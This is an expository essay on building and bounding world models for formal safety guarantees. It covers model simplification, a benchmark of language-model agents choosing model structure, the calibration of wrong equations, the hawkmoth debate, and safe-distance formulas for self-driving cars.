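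A formal world model has to state the conditions under which its equations hold. An engineer who wanted a proof about an air duct might restrict the model to speeds below 100 metres a second, then use the equations to prove that the flow never exceeds that limit. The proof is not circular, because a flow that speeds up continuously must reach the limit before it passes it, and the equations still hold until then. But the figure of 100 comes from knowledge about air that the equations do not contain.

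### Which choices follow rules

Dimensional analysis is the oldest procedure that can replace judgment. It works because a law of physics cannot depend on whether people measure in metres or feet. The resistance of a ship of a given shape depends on its length and speed, the density and viscosity of the water, and gravity. Those five quantities and the resistance combine into three numbers without units, so engineers can test a small model in a tank and work out the resistance of a real ship.

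*Models in Science* uses a 1:100 model ship to show that converting the model's results to full scale takes more than multiplying by 100. To reproduce the waves of a ship that travels at 5 metres a second, the model has to move at 0.5 metres a second, and its wave resistance is then a millionth of the ship's. To reproduce the friction of the water, it would have to move at 500 metres a second. It cannot do both, so engineers match the waves and calculate the friction separately. The rule reveals the conflict, but engineers have to know which effect they can calculate, and they have to supply the list of quantities. If they leave out gravity, the method still gives a formula, but it describes a ship that makes no waves.

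A modeller can also check separation of scales by calculation. At 2 litres a second, a valve that takes a hundredth of a second to shut lets in 0.02 litres, which is negligible against the 5 litres of spare room in the tank proof. A valve that takes 3 seconds lets in 6 litres, more than the spare room, so the modeller has to include the closing time. For more complicated systems, mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, a modeller may replace a fast quantity with the value it settles at, with an error that shrinks as the gap between the time scales widens. These results apply only if the fast quantity does settle and someone has already included it in the model.

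Computers can carry out some simplifications entirely. Balanced truncation is an algorithm for stable linear models, in which effects are proportional to causes. It scores combinations of variables by how strongly the inputs affect them and how strongly they affect the outputs, then discards those with the lowest scores. The error is at most twice the sum of the discarded scores. If these add up to 0.01, the error in the output is at most 0.02 times the size of the input, both measured over the whole run. A person still chooses the inputs and outputs, which amounts to choosing the question and the boundary.

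These procedures all shrink an existing list or model. An algorithm could find that, among the 10,000 simulated townspeople, those with equal numbers of meetings are interchangeable, and merge them into six compartments. But it could not discover from the original three compartments alone that some people meet nine times as many people as others do.

How much judgment a modeller needs therefore depends on how much earlier work has settled. A ship designer can take the five quantities from earlier engineers and largely follow the rules from there. An epidemiologist facing a new disease may not yet know whether it spreads through the air, by touch or in the water supply, and a method for shrinking models cannot add a transmission route that the original model left out.

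## How well AI systems choose a model's structure

An AI system that could replace a scientist's judgment about structure would have to add the transmission route that nobody had listed. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how often current AI systems do something comparable. Nine language models each investigated 80 simulated systems, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, found an adequate model for 48 of them.

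### How Unsatz works

In one task, the language model (called an agent here because it acts by calling tools) receives a short description of a miniature ecosystem. The agent can measure two populations and adjust a nutrient feed. The description gives the range of each setting, the price of each experiment and a budget of 243 units, and includes a warning that every reading is noisy and some may be uninformative. It omits the most important fact, which is that the ecosystem contains two unmeasured resources. Each resource feeds one population while the other uses it up, so the populations compete only through the resources.

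A standard run uses 2 units of the agent's budget. The agent can choose the starting populations for 3 units, add a pulse to one of them for 6, hold one fixed for 8, or change the feed for 10. A run that starts outside the ordinary range and lasts up to three times as long uses 14. The agent can also read one hidden quantity at one moment for 15 units. If it asks for a third hidden quantity when there are only two, it gets nothing back, so it can spend units to find out how many exist. The budget is always 2.5 to 4 times what the agent would need for a set of experiments sufficient to fit the true equations.

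The agent writes each hypothesis as a short program that names the quantities, marks which are hidden, and gives an equation for each, with the coefficients left blank. A separate fitting program, the same for every agent, searches for the coefficients that best match the data and reports the remaining error. The agent cannot run its own code. This setup keeps an agent from doing badly merely because it estimates numbers poorly, so its result depends mainly on the structure it proposed and the experiments it chose.

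Only the last program the agent submits counts. The scorer runs it in conditions outside the ordinary range, under interventions that include some unavailable to the agent, and over periods up to ten times the standard length. For systems without randomness, the scorer divides the average prediction error in each group of tests by the system's own variation, and the agent solves the system if the result is below 0.1 in every group. For random systems, the scorer compares the predicted spread of outcomes with the true one.

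A program can pass even if its equations differ from the true ones. Of the 230 final programs that passed, 224 had different terms from the true equations and 25 had a different number of hidden quantities. GPT-6 Astra solved the ecosystem after using 242 of its 243 units. It established that there were exactly two hidden resources, fitted both one-resource and two-resource programs, and submitted a program with an error of 0.091 that was still wrong about which population uses up which resource.

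### How the nine models did

The systems come from 20 domains, including chemical reactions, networks, waves and populations of interacting individuals. The table shows how many of each kind the models solved and what the 80 investigations cost.

| Language model | All (80) | Changing over time (36) | Spread over space (12) | Static or causal (16) | Random (16) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
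| GPT-6 Astra | 48 | 18 | 12 | 9 | 9 | $959 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 38 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 7 | $1,687 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 24 | 4 | 12 | 7 | 1 | $618 |
| Grok 4.6 | 23 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 3 | $397 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 23 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 2 | $498 |
| GLM 5.3 | 22 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 | $446 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 18 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 5 | $43 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 | $83 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 1 | $729 |

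The gaps between first and second place and between second and third are larger than chance would easily explain, but the other seven systems are too close to rank. Half of Qwen's investigations and a quarter of GLM's stopped when they reached the model's limit on text length, which may have lowered both models' scores.

Ji and colleagues also tried older equation-finding algorithms and neural networks on the 64 systems without randomness, using data the researchers had obtained for them. Together these methods solved 14 systems, while GPT solved 39 and Claude solved 31. The older methods did about as well as the two language models only on the static and causal systems, where the task is close to ordinary curve fitting.

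### Why the agents failed

An agent can fail because it proposed the wrong structure or because its experiments did not provide enough data to find the right one. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) found no test that separates these causes in the first generation of AI systems for scientific discovery. Ji and colleagues knew the true equations, so they could separate the causes by fitting the true structure to the data each agent had collected in the 490 failed investigations. The fitted model passed the hidden tests in 268 investigations, which means those agents had enough data. In another 180, it passed only if the fitting program started from the true coefficients. The data were inadequate in the remaining 42.

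They also swapped data between agents. On systems that GPT had solved and another agent had failed, GPT's structure passed in 193 of 210 cases when fitted to the failing agent's data. The failing agents' structures passed in 11 of 197 cases when fitted to GPT's data.

The 180 intermediate cases suggest that the fitting program somewhat affected the results. An agent could have proposed the right structure, received a poor fit because the program started from bad guesses, and dropped the idea. Ji and colleagues retried 248 failed final programs with a longer search for coefficients, which fixed none of them, but this test didn't cover ideas the agents had already dropped.

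Some errors had little to do with science. In one spectroscopy task, Claude, Kimi and DeepSeek all left out the lines connecting the experimental settings to the equations, so their programs ignored the settings. Claude tried a minimal example, found the omission and corrected it. Kimi attributed the failure to the fitting program and submitted a constant. The two lowest-scoring models trailed the top two by 52 systems, and such slips account for at most 8 of those.

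More often, agents found the right quantities but used the wrong equations. In a network of twelve linked quantities, GPT and DeepSeek both identified all 16 links. In GPT's equations, the influence of one quantity on another levels off as the difference between them grows, and its error was 0.094. In DeepSeek's, the influence stays proportional to the difference, and its error was 0.97. Agents also modelled too much. Where some channels were uninformative, 115 of 127 final programs tried to predict at least one of them.

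Another problem was that a model could fit its own data closely and still be wrong. DeepSeek revised its equations for the ecosystem and cut the error on its own data by 76 per cent, but the error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126. The new equations let one population grow without limit once it passed a threshold, which DeepSeek's experiments at a low feed rate had never reached. On the systems without randomness, about half of the failed programs that ran properly matched their own data closely, as the compartment model of the epidemic had.

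Hidden quantities explain only part of the difficulty. Ji and colleagues had four of the language models reinvestigate 18 systems with hidden quantities, this time with every quantity measured. Successes rose from 8 to 17 out of 72. The same models had solved 45 of 60 comparable investigations of systems that never had hidden quantities, so the systems with hidden quantities must also have been harder in other ways. In the original runs, agents that settled on the right number of hidden quantities still had to write down how those quantities change, and they did no better than the rest.

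In a further experiment, agents did better when they already knew part of the answer. They investigated a new system that shared one mechanism with an earlier one. Agents with a correct program for the earlier system, whether they had found it or been given it, solved the new one in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. On a control system that lacked the shared mechanism, the two groups succeeded in 2 of 42 and 1 of 64 attempts. A library of mechanisms that scientists already trust might therefore help an AI modeller, although even agents with a correct program failed most of the time.

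### How much structure other tests hand over

Most earlier benchmarks leave fewer choices to the agent. At one extreme, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives agents 20 candidate mechanisms for a chemical reaction and five rounds of experiments to tell them apart. The table, based mostly on Ji and colleagues, compares four better-known benchmarks with Unsatz.

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What it has to decide |
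|---|---|---|
| LLM-SRBench | A fixed set of data and the variables | The equation |
| BoxingGym | The variables of a model taken from the scientific literature | Up to 10 experiments, and how to predict and explain the results |
| NewtonBench | The variables of a physical law that the designers have altered | Up to 200 experiments, and the form of the altered law |
| DiscoverPhysics | The positions and velocities of visible particles | Up to 16 rounds of experiments, the force law, and in some worlds whether hidden particles exist |
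| Unsatz | The measured channels, the adjustable settings and a modelling language | The experiments, the hidden quantities, which channels matter, and all the equations |

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes that NewtonBench covers only cases where the relevant variables are already known. A good score therefore shows that an agent can find how given variables combine, but not that it would notice if a relevant one were missing.

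*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Unsatz. It tested eleven language models on 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as forces that reverse periodically. To pass, an agent had to predict the particles' paths and explain the law, and another language model graded the explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 11 worlds within five attempts. The strongest models consistently failed where they had to uncover something hidden, such as extra dimensions or an invisible kind of particle. GPT-5.5 predicted paths more accurately than Claude but explained them slightly less well. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and then refine the numbers.

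They attribute most failures to too little experimentation, whereas Ji and colleagues blame the choice of structure. Ji and colleagues' evidence is more direct because they fitted the true structure to each failed agent's data. But they deliberately set generous budgets, so a lack of data was bound to be a smaller obstacle than in a science where each measurement takes months.

### Whether a better procedure can replace a better model

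A weaker language model might do as well as a stronger one if ordinary software did part of the work. Mandve and Fernando (2026) tested this in *Explore, Then Commit*, using NewtonBench and two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. In their procedure, the language model proposes equations, a program chooses the measurements and computes some statistics, and the model then gives a final law in response to a fresh prompt. On the medium tasks, when the models could also run code, the procedure raised the smaller model's success rate from 17 to 40 per cent and GPT-4.1's from 38 to 43 per cent, narrowing the gap between them from 21 percentage points to 3.

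The gain was concentrated in a few of the 12 laws, and choosing measurements at random worked about as well as choosing them cleverly. Some of the benefit may have come from the automatic statistics. If the hidden law is y = 3a²/b, then

log y = log 3 + 2 log a − log b,

and a straight-line fit to the logarithms gives the exponents 2 and −1 directly. The procedure included such a fit, so it already contained a useful guess about structure. Neither language model ever recovered the altered version of the Bose–Einstein law, whose textbook form contains an exponential.

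Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, give the software a larger role. A language model proposes forms of equation, and a numerical program fits each one and weighs it by its evidence Z. The evidence is the probability of the data under that form, averaged over the coefficient values that seemed plausible beforehand. A form therefore gains little from being flexible enough to fit anything. Its weight is

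w = Z / (sum of Z over all the forms proposed).

The program then chooses the experiment that it expects to reveal most about the forms and their coefficients.

To see what this added, the researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 throughout and gave every method the same data and the same 12 forms, one of which was correct. When the program fitted the coefficients and chose the form, the prediction error was 4.7 times lower than when Claude predicted results directly. The program picked the right form in 85 per cent of cases and Claude in 79 per cent, though Claude did better on the NewtonBench tasks.

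But the weights always add up to 1, even if every form is wrong. Two false forms with evidence of 0.003 and 0.001 get weights of 75 and 25 per cent, which don't show that the true form is missing. Outside this controlled comparison, the list can include the right form only if the language model proposes it.

In Murphy's *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), the software calls a language model only when its existing equations predict badly. After six experiments on each simulated diabetes patient, it predicted blood glucose under new combinations of meals and insulin more accurately than the alternatives. Its models had at most six internal variables, while the simulator had 13, so an adequate model could be much simpler than the system. However, the search began with four models Murphy supplied, and his chemistry experiments began with nine standard mechanisms. He used GPT-5.6 Luna for the main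 experiments and did not systematically compare language models.

Few studies compare how well different AI models choose a model's structure. *LLM-ACES* (2026) ran one procedure on 63 systems with two small models, and recovered the right structure for 71 per cent of them with GPT-4o-mini and 69 per cent with Qwen3-32B. That is impressive for small models, but no frontier model was tested, so it is unclear how much a stronger one would have added.

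Unsatz is the better test of this because all nine language models used the same tools, including the numerical fitting that helped so much in the experiments by Yuh and colleagues. Their scores still ranged from 17 to 48. Better selection among the submitted programs would have added little, since the agent had submitted a passing program and then replaced it in only 7 of the 490 failures. But agents also fitted many programs they never submitted, and some of those may have been good.

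Repeated attempts are another possible substitute for a stronger model. DeepSeek solved 18 systems on its first attempt and 25 in at least one of three attempts, still far fewer than GPT or Claude solved in a single attempt. Someone would also have to work out which attempt was right. None of the papers on procedures tests a weak language model on Unsatz, so a good procedure might close much of the gap there too.

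### From simulated systems to real ones

Every system in Unsatz is itself a program in the language the agents use, with at most 16 coefficients, so an agent can always express the right structure if it thinks of it. Real systems may not be expressible this way, though the language is fairly broad. Ji and colleagues checked 368 named scientific models, including standard ones from ecology and physics, and could express 362 within the rules. The measurements in Unsatz can be noisy, distorted or irrelevant, but they lack other problems found in real data, such as instruments that drift out of calibration and mislabeled samples.

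In one respect, the benchmark is harder than much real modelling. Engineers can often start from established equations, whereas the benchmark's generator assembles equations partly at random and, in most domains, rejects any that match a list of 300 known laws. The benchmark has no scores from human scientists for comparison, so GPT-6 Astra's 48 out of 80 does not show whether it is better or worse than an expert at the same task.

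The pass mark doesn't match what a safety proof needs either. It limits the average error, so a program can pass even if it is badly wrong at the moment a tank overflows. However, a cautious model may not need such accurate predictions. If the permitted error rises from 0.1 to 0.5, GPT solves 71 systems, Claude 68 and the best of the others 50. More AI systems can therefore build rough models, but a rough model can support a proof only if someone can put a limit on its errors.

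### How quickly weaker models catch up

If the best AI of the day can choose a world model's structure well and weaker systems soon match it, the need for a frontier model is temporary. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) estimated the delay on general benchmarks for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He put the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models at the start of December. The delay varies by skill, and in October the research group Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

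Nobody has measured how many months open-weight models lag in choosing structures. The earlier Kimi K3 solved 17 systems on Unsatz, barely a third of GPT-6 Astra's total, which suggests that the gap in this skill was still wide. In the DiscoverPhysics tests, the best open-weight models passed 2 of the 22 worlds within five attempts, while GPT-5.4 passed 1 and its successor GPT-5.5 passed 8. The open-weight models thus roughly matched one version of GPT but were far behind the next. They also did about as well with random experiments as with ones they chose themselves, which suggests that they gained little from choosing.

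Cheaper systems will probably reach GPT-6 Astra's present level, and DeepSeek's 80 investigations already cost less than a twentieth as much as Astra's. But by then they may also be as good as Astra at breaking into networks, so waiting would make the work cheaper but might not make it safer.

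## Uncertain numbers and uncertain equations

Parametric uncertainty is doubt about the values of a model's parameters when its structure is right. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the structure itself, such as whether an equation lacks a term. Measurements usually narrow down a parameter's value. But Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) point out in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* that if a model's structure is wrong, no set of parameter values will make it correct.

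Suppose 10 grams of duckweed, a small floating plant, start growing on a pond at a rate of 0.3 a day. If nothing limits the growth, the weight in grams after t days is

10e^(0.3t).

If the pond has room for only 1,000 grams, growth slows as the surface fills, and the weight is

1,000/(1 + 99e^(−0.3t)).

On day 5 the formulas give about 45 and 43 grams. On day 20 they give about 4,030 and 800.

### Fitting the rate

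Modellers usually use Bayesian fitting to estimate the rate with a realistic margin of error. The modeller gives each possible rate a prior probability, which reflects what people believed before the measurements. A program works out how likely the measurements would be at each rate, multiplies that by the prior, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

With unlimited growth, three possible rates, 0.27, 0.30 and 0.33, predict 38.6, 44.8 and 52.1 grams on day 5. The rates have equal priors. The scales read 43 grams, with a typical error of 2 grams. If errors follow a bell curve, the likelihoods of that reading are in the ratio 0.09 to 0.66 to almost zero, so the three rates now have probabilities of about 12, 88 and 0 per cent. Real programs do the same over a continuous range of rates. But all three candidates assume unlimited growth, so no reading could have moved any probability to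 a model with a cap on growth.

Suppose the pond does have a cap, but a biologist assumes unlimited growth and weighs the duckweed daily for five days, to within about 5 per cent. A typical fit gives a rate of 0.294, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.281 to 0.307, which contains the true rate. Projecting that interval to day 20 gives between 2,800 and 4,600 grams, but the pond will hold only 800. The biologist can't see the error in the early measurements, because the best unlimited curve stays within half a per cent of the capped one for all five days.

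*Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty* (2025) describes the same failure in a different fitted model. Outside the range of the data, the model's error kept growing, but its stated margin of error did not widen to match.

### A correction term for wrong equations

Statisticians can allow for wrong equations by adding a term for the model's own error. Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed the best-known version in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001) and tried it on data from a release of nuclear radiation at Tomsk. In a simplified form,

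measurement = model(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise,

where x stands for the conditions, θ for the parameters, and δ for the discrepancy between the model and reality. The program estimates θ and δ together. For δ it typically uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over smooth curves. Before the program sees any data, the curves centre on zero. Measurements then pull them up or down nearby. Without δ, as *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) explains, fitting distorts the parameters to make up for a faulty structure.

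O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, illustrated this with an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work. Without friction it would deliver 0.65x, but with friction it delivers 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). He fitted a straight line through the origin to noisy measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4. The slope was 0.562 (standard error 0.029) with 11 measurements and 0.571 (standard error 0.012) with 91. The extra data reduced the standard error around a wrong value, leaving the true slope of 0.65 more than six standard errors away. At an effort of 20, the fitted line predicts 11.4 units of work, but the machine delivers 6.5.

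Adding δ widens the margin of error on the slope, and the margin no longer shrinks misleadingly as data accumulate. The estimate still misses 0.65, because the data cannot determine how much of the output comes from the line and how much from the correction. For any slope, some curve δ makes the total fit perfectly. At an effort of 2, for example, the machine delivers 1.18, which fits a slope of 0.65 with a correction of −0.12 as well as a slope of 0.5 with a correction of +0.18.

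The data determine the sum of the two much better than either part. Within the range of the measurements, O'Hagan's predictions were right and improved with more data. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, likewise describe the method as unstable for estimating parameters but more robust for prediction. Far outside the measured range, the data no longer keep the correction away from zero, so the forecast reverts to the faulty line.

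Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, recovered the true slope only after they gave the program realistic prior knowledge about the discrepancy. They specified that it was zero and flat at zero effort and sloped downwards at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. An engineer could supply this without an equation for friction, knowing only that friction wastes effort and matters little when the machine is barely working. Forecasting far beyond the data also requires knowing how the discrepancy behaves where nobody has measured it.

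Newer methods still depend on such knowledge. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, Li and Xiong (2026) separate the error that remains when the parameters are right from the error that wrong parameters cause. They used this method to predict how the mirrors in chip-making machines respond to temperatures well above those in the fitted data, and it did much better than existing methods. But to tell the two errors apart, the user has to fix the average of the first error over chosen ranges of conditions, and the default is zero. For O'Hagan's machine, that default would be wrong over any range, because friction always reduces the output. It would be nearly right at very low effort, but the user would have to know about the friction to choose that range.

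A program can sometimes detect that it needs a correction. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding one when the errors left after fitting form a smooth pattern instead of random scatter, or when predictions get worse under new conditions. In the duckweed example, the errors would show no smooth pattern for the first five days. By day 10 the biologist would measure 169 grams where the fitted curve gives 189, a shortfall that would be hard to explain by weighing error. A Gaussian process could learn that shortfall, but its correction would return towards zero beyond the last measurement, and the forecast would climb back towards unlimited growth.

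### Using several models

When modellers can list the rival structures, they can fit each one and average the forecasts. Bayesian model averaging weights each model by its prior probability multiplied by its evidence, the measure that Yuh and colleagues used to choose between equations. If the biologist thinks a cap is as likely as not, five days of measurements will barely change the models' weights. The average forecast for day 20 is then about 2,400 grams, which is implausible under either model. Reporting a roughly even chance of 800 or 4,000 grams is more informative.

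A fault that all the candidate models share can also make the comparison go wrong. *Model Selection in Systems Biology Depends on Experimental Design* tests this with simulated data from a model to which researchers want to add one more molecule. It puts errors into the existing part, which both rival versions of the addition use, to see how large the errors must be before the worse version is selected. That size varies with the system and the models.

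Climate scientists and weather forecasters use ensembles, which are sets of simulations that differ in their starting conditions, parameters or equations. If the simulations disagree, the forecast is clearly uncertain, but agreement is less informative. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) note in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* that seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy struck the New York area in 2012, the European forecasting centre's ensemble accurately predicted the landfall, while an American one predicted that the storm would head out to sea. Both ensembles varied their starting conditions, but small structural differences between the two weather models affected the forecasts more.

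The ozone hole is a starker case. It forms because chlorine compounds from industrial gases react on the surfaces of clouds high above the poles. A model without those reactions would not have produced the hole under any starting conditions. An ensemble of such models could have given similar results and all been wrong, just as a hundred duckweed simulations with slightly different rates would all miss the cap. Nabergall and colleagues raise the same possibility for a much warmer planet, where processes missing from today's climate models might begin. The spread of an ensemble therefore measures how much existing models disagree, and the true error can be larger.

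### Whether small structural errors ruin forecasts

Frigg and colleagues argue that even a tiny structural error can make a forecast useless. They imagine fish in a pond whose density, as a fraction of the maximum, is r. A forecaster believes that next week's density will be

4r(1 − r).

The true equation has a small extra term, and the two equations never differ by more than 0.005 over a single week. Both are chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting density grow quickly. The forecaster allows for this by running forecasts from 1,024 slightly different starting densities and reporting probabilities.

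The forecast still resembles the one from the true equation after four weeks, but after eight weeks the two barely overlap, and the forecaster gives high probability to densities that won't occur. Frigg and colleagues repeated the test from 2,048 random starting points and found reasonable agreement at eight weeks in only about a quarter of them.

They also simulated casinos that took bets four weeks ahead, with odds based on the faulty equation. The gamblers followed simple rules and had no information that the casinos lacked. Each casino started with £1 million. Most went bust within a few rounds, and the last closed after 40.

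This sensitivity to a model's structure is known as the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, which concerns starting conditions. Frigg and colleagues think it is common in nonlinear models, in which effects are not proportional to causes. They want anyone who makes quantitative forecasts with such a model to show first that small changes to its equations would not change its behaviour much. They acknowledge that they know of no rigorous proof of the general claim.

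Nabergall and colleagues reply that the fish example is contrived. They proved that any change to such an equation can pass the test of a small one-step error if it is scaled down enough. The equations close to the forecaster's therefore include some that diverge from it within weeks and some that stay close forever, and the example gives no reason to expect the first kind. They also reject the appeal to structural stability, a mathematical property that a system lacks if even one nearby equation behaves qualitatively differently. Lacking it does not imply that errors are large or common. The solar system lacks it, they note, and astronomers predict the planets very well.

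They accept that structural error can dominate in practice, as it did with Sandy, and conclude that scientists must examine each case. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) argue that these criticisms fail and that structural error limits in principle the probability forecasts that structurally unstable models can provide.

Nabergall and colleagues have the better case about science in general, because one example cannot show that most nonlinear models fail. But their defence gives less support to a safety proof. A weather forecaster can cite a record of forecasts that were usually close, whereas a proof requires a justified limit on the error in the case at hand. Frigg and colleagues want to impose roughly that requirement.

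The fish example also shows why a proof may still hold when a structural error ruins a forecast. Both equations keep the density between 0 and 1 indefinitely, so "the fish never exceed the pond's maximum" is true under either one, even when their forecasts for week 8 are completely different. A modeller who needs only such a limit can avoid much of the dispute.

### The chance that the model is wrong

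Dalrymple and colleagues put a lower bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ on the probability that a guarantee holds, where ε is the greatest chance that the world model is wrong at any one of n steps. The proved property holds if the model is right at every step, and each step multiplies the chance of that by at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the bound is about 37 per cent. Raising it to 99 per cent over the same number of steps would require an ε of about one in 100,000.

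The multiplication is valid only if ε is an upper bound on the chance of an error at each step, given that no error has happened so far. If ε bounds only the overall chance at each step, the guarantee can be much weaker. In the worst case, every run of 1,000 steps contains exactly one error, equally likely to fall at any step. Each step then has an error probability of 0.001, but no run is error-free.

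A modeller could estimate ε from a record of success, but would need about 3,000 independent steps without an error to be 95 per cent confident that ε is below 0.001. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a car that drives a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles. That inference is generous, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of a clean record. Three million miles without intervention would give 95 per cent confidence, provided that road conditions stayed the same.

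A missing mechanism violates that condition. The unlimited duckweed model predicts the next day's weight to within 5 per cent for the first ten days, then misses by more than that every day afterwards. However many ponds the biologist observed for those ten days, the record would contain no evidence of what happened on the eleventh.

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose inferring a probability distribution over many possible models from the data, so that the guarantee reflects uncertainty about which model is true. The modeller could then add up the probabilities of all the models in which the property fails. They note that the exact calculation is usually intractable, though approximate methods are improving. In practice a program considers a limited family of models, so the total leaves out any model outside that family. An expert could add an allowance for the omitted models, but with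 no record of comparable cases, that figure would be a guess.

### Turning a missing mechanism into a number

A biologist who realizes that duckweed needs open water can add a cap to the equation without knowing its size. Unlimited growth is then the special case in which the cap is infinite, so the question about structure becomes a question about a parameter, which an ordinary fitting program can handle. After five days, the measurements would barely constrain the cap, and the forecast for day 20 might run from a few hundred grams to several thousand, depending on which caps the biologist considered possible. After ten days, the program could estimate the cap only to within a factor of about two. These forecasts are vaguer than the one from unlimited growth, but they allow for the 800 grams that the pond will actually hold.

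A fitting program can estimate parameters, compare the model structures it is given and learn a correction within the range of the data, all without much scientific judgment. It can't widen a forecast to allow for a mechanism that is missing from its equations and hasn't yet affected the measurements. Fixing the duckweed model doesn't take a brilliant scientist, because growth with a cap is standard in ecology textbooks and a program could try it automatically. For O'Hagan's machine, it was enough to know which way friction pushes the result. The reactions on polar clouds were harder to anticipate, and scientists worked out their role only after measurements over Antarctica had revealed the ozone hole.

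## Models that bound outcomes instead of predicting them

A biologist who doesn't know about a cap on duckweed growth can still set an upper limit on how much the pond will hold. If the plants never grow faster than 0.3 a day, 10 grams can become at most about 4,030 grams by day 20. This limit is correct even though the same figure was wrong as a forecast, since the pond will hold 800 grams. The biologist doesn't need to know about the cap, cold nights or ducks eating the plants, because these only slow the growth.

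This makes the model a sound over-approximation of the pond. The limit is tight enough to show that the weight stays below 5,000 grams, but not that it stays below 1,000.

### How a loose model stays sound

Dalrymple and colleagues give an exact condition for soundness. The modeller sorts the states of the real system into the coarser states of the model. The real system then takes a step and lands in some coarse state. The model is sound if it always allows that coarse state as a next step from the one where the system began. If f is a step of the real system, g a step of the model and h the sorting, the condition is

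f∘h ⪯ h∘g,

where the left-hand function in each pair acts first, and ⪯ means that everything possible on the left is also possible on the right.

Suppose a model of the water tank has three coarse states: low (85 litres or less), high (above 85 and up to 100) and overflowing. The model allows a low tank to stay low or become high by the next reading, and a high tank to stay high or become low. A real tank that rises from 80 to 88 litres goes from low to high, which the model allows. But if the pipe can deliver 4 litres a second, the tank can rise from 85 to 105 litres in the five seconds between readings. The condition then fails, because the model doesn't allow a low tank to overflow in one step. An engineer who has justified the condition for every five-second step has justified it for runs of any length, as long as the tank itself doesn't change.

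Modellers can allow for what they don't know in several ways. An interval lets a quantity, such as the inflow to the tank, take any value between two limits. A nondeterministic model can let a driver brake, coast or accelerate. A differential inclusion replaces an equation for a rate of change with a range of rates. If a car is travelling at 30 metres per second and its acceleration can be anything from −8 to 2 metres per second squared, then after one second its speed will be between 22 and 32 metres per second and it will have covered between 26 and 31 metres. These bounds hold whether the car slowed because of its brakes, a hill or a dead engine.

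A model can also use a set of possible probabilities to bound the chance of an outcome. For example, an engineer may know only that a pump's probability of failing on any given day is at most one in 1,000. The probability of at least one failure in 30 days is then at most 3 per cent, even if failures on different days are linked.

### A safe distance between two cars

To predict when the driver in front will brake, a modeller would need to know what that driver can see and is thinking about. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, avoided this problem in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* by assuming the worst behaviour within stated limits. They called their rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They wanted a model because test driving would take too long. By their estimate, showing that a car causes no more than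 one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and those miles would have to be driven again after any change to the planning software.

The rear car travels at speed v and the front car at speed w. In the worst case, the front car brakes at its maximum rate B. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, during which it may be accelerating at up to a, and then brakes at b or harder. The rear car covers vρ + aρ²/2 while responding and (v + aρ)²/(2b) while braking. The front car covers w²/(2B) before it stops. The safe gap is the difference, or zero if that is negative:

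d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

If both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a = 2 and B = 8, a rear car with ρ = 1 and b = 4 needs

30 + 1 + 128 − 56 = 103 metres.

If it responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 39 metres. The familiar two-second rule would give 60.

While the gap is larger than d, the rear car may drive freely within the limits. Once the gap shrinks to d, it must respond within ρ seconds and brake at b or harder. Since d leaves room for exactly that response, the rear car cannot hit the one in front. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved this with a theorem prover. They modeled the two cars as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete decisions, and let each car choose any acceleration within its limits, so the proof covers every style of driving the limits allow.

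The formula compares the places where the two cars stop, which is enough only if the front car can brake harder than the rear car does, a condition that is easy to overlook. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines the opposite case. Suppose a rear car at 30 m/s responds instantly and brakes at 8 m/s², while a front car at 20 m/s brakes at 4 m/s². The formula gives a safe gap of 6.25 metres. But the rear car gains 12.5 metres on the front car before their speeds match, so it hits the front car even though its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for such cases. Strauss and Mitsch state the braking condition, b < B, among the written assumptions of their proof, where a reader can question it.

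### Who sets the limits

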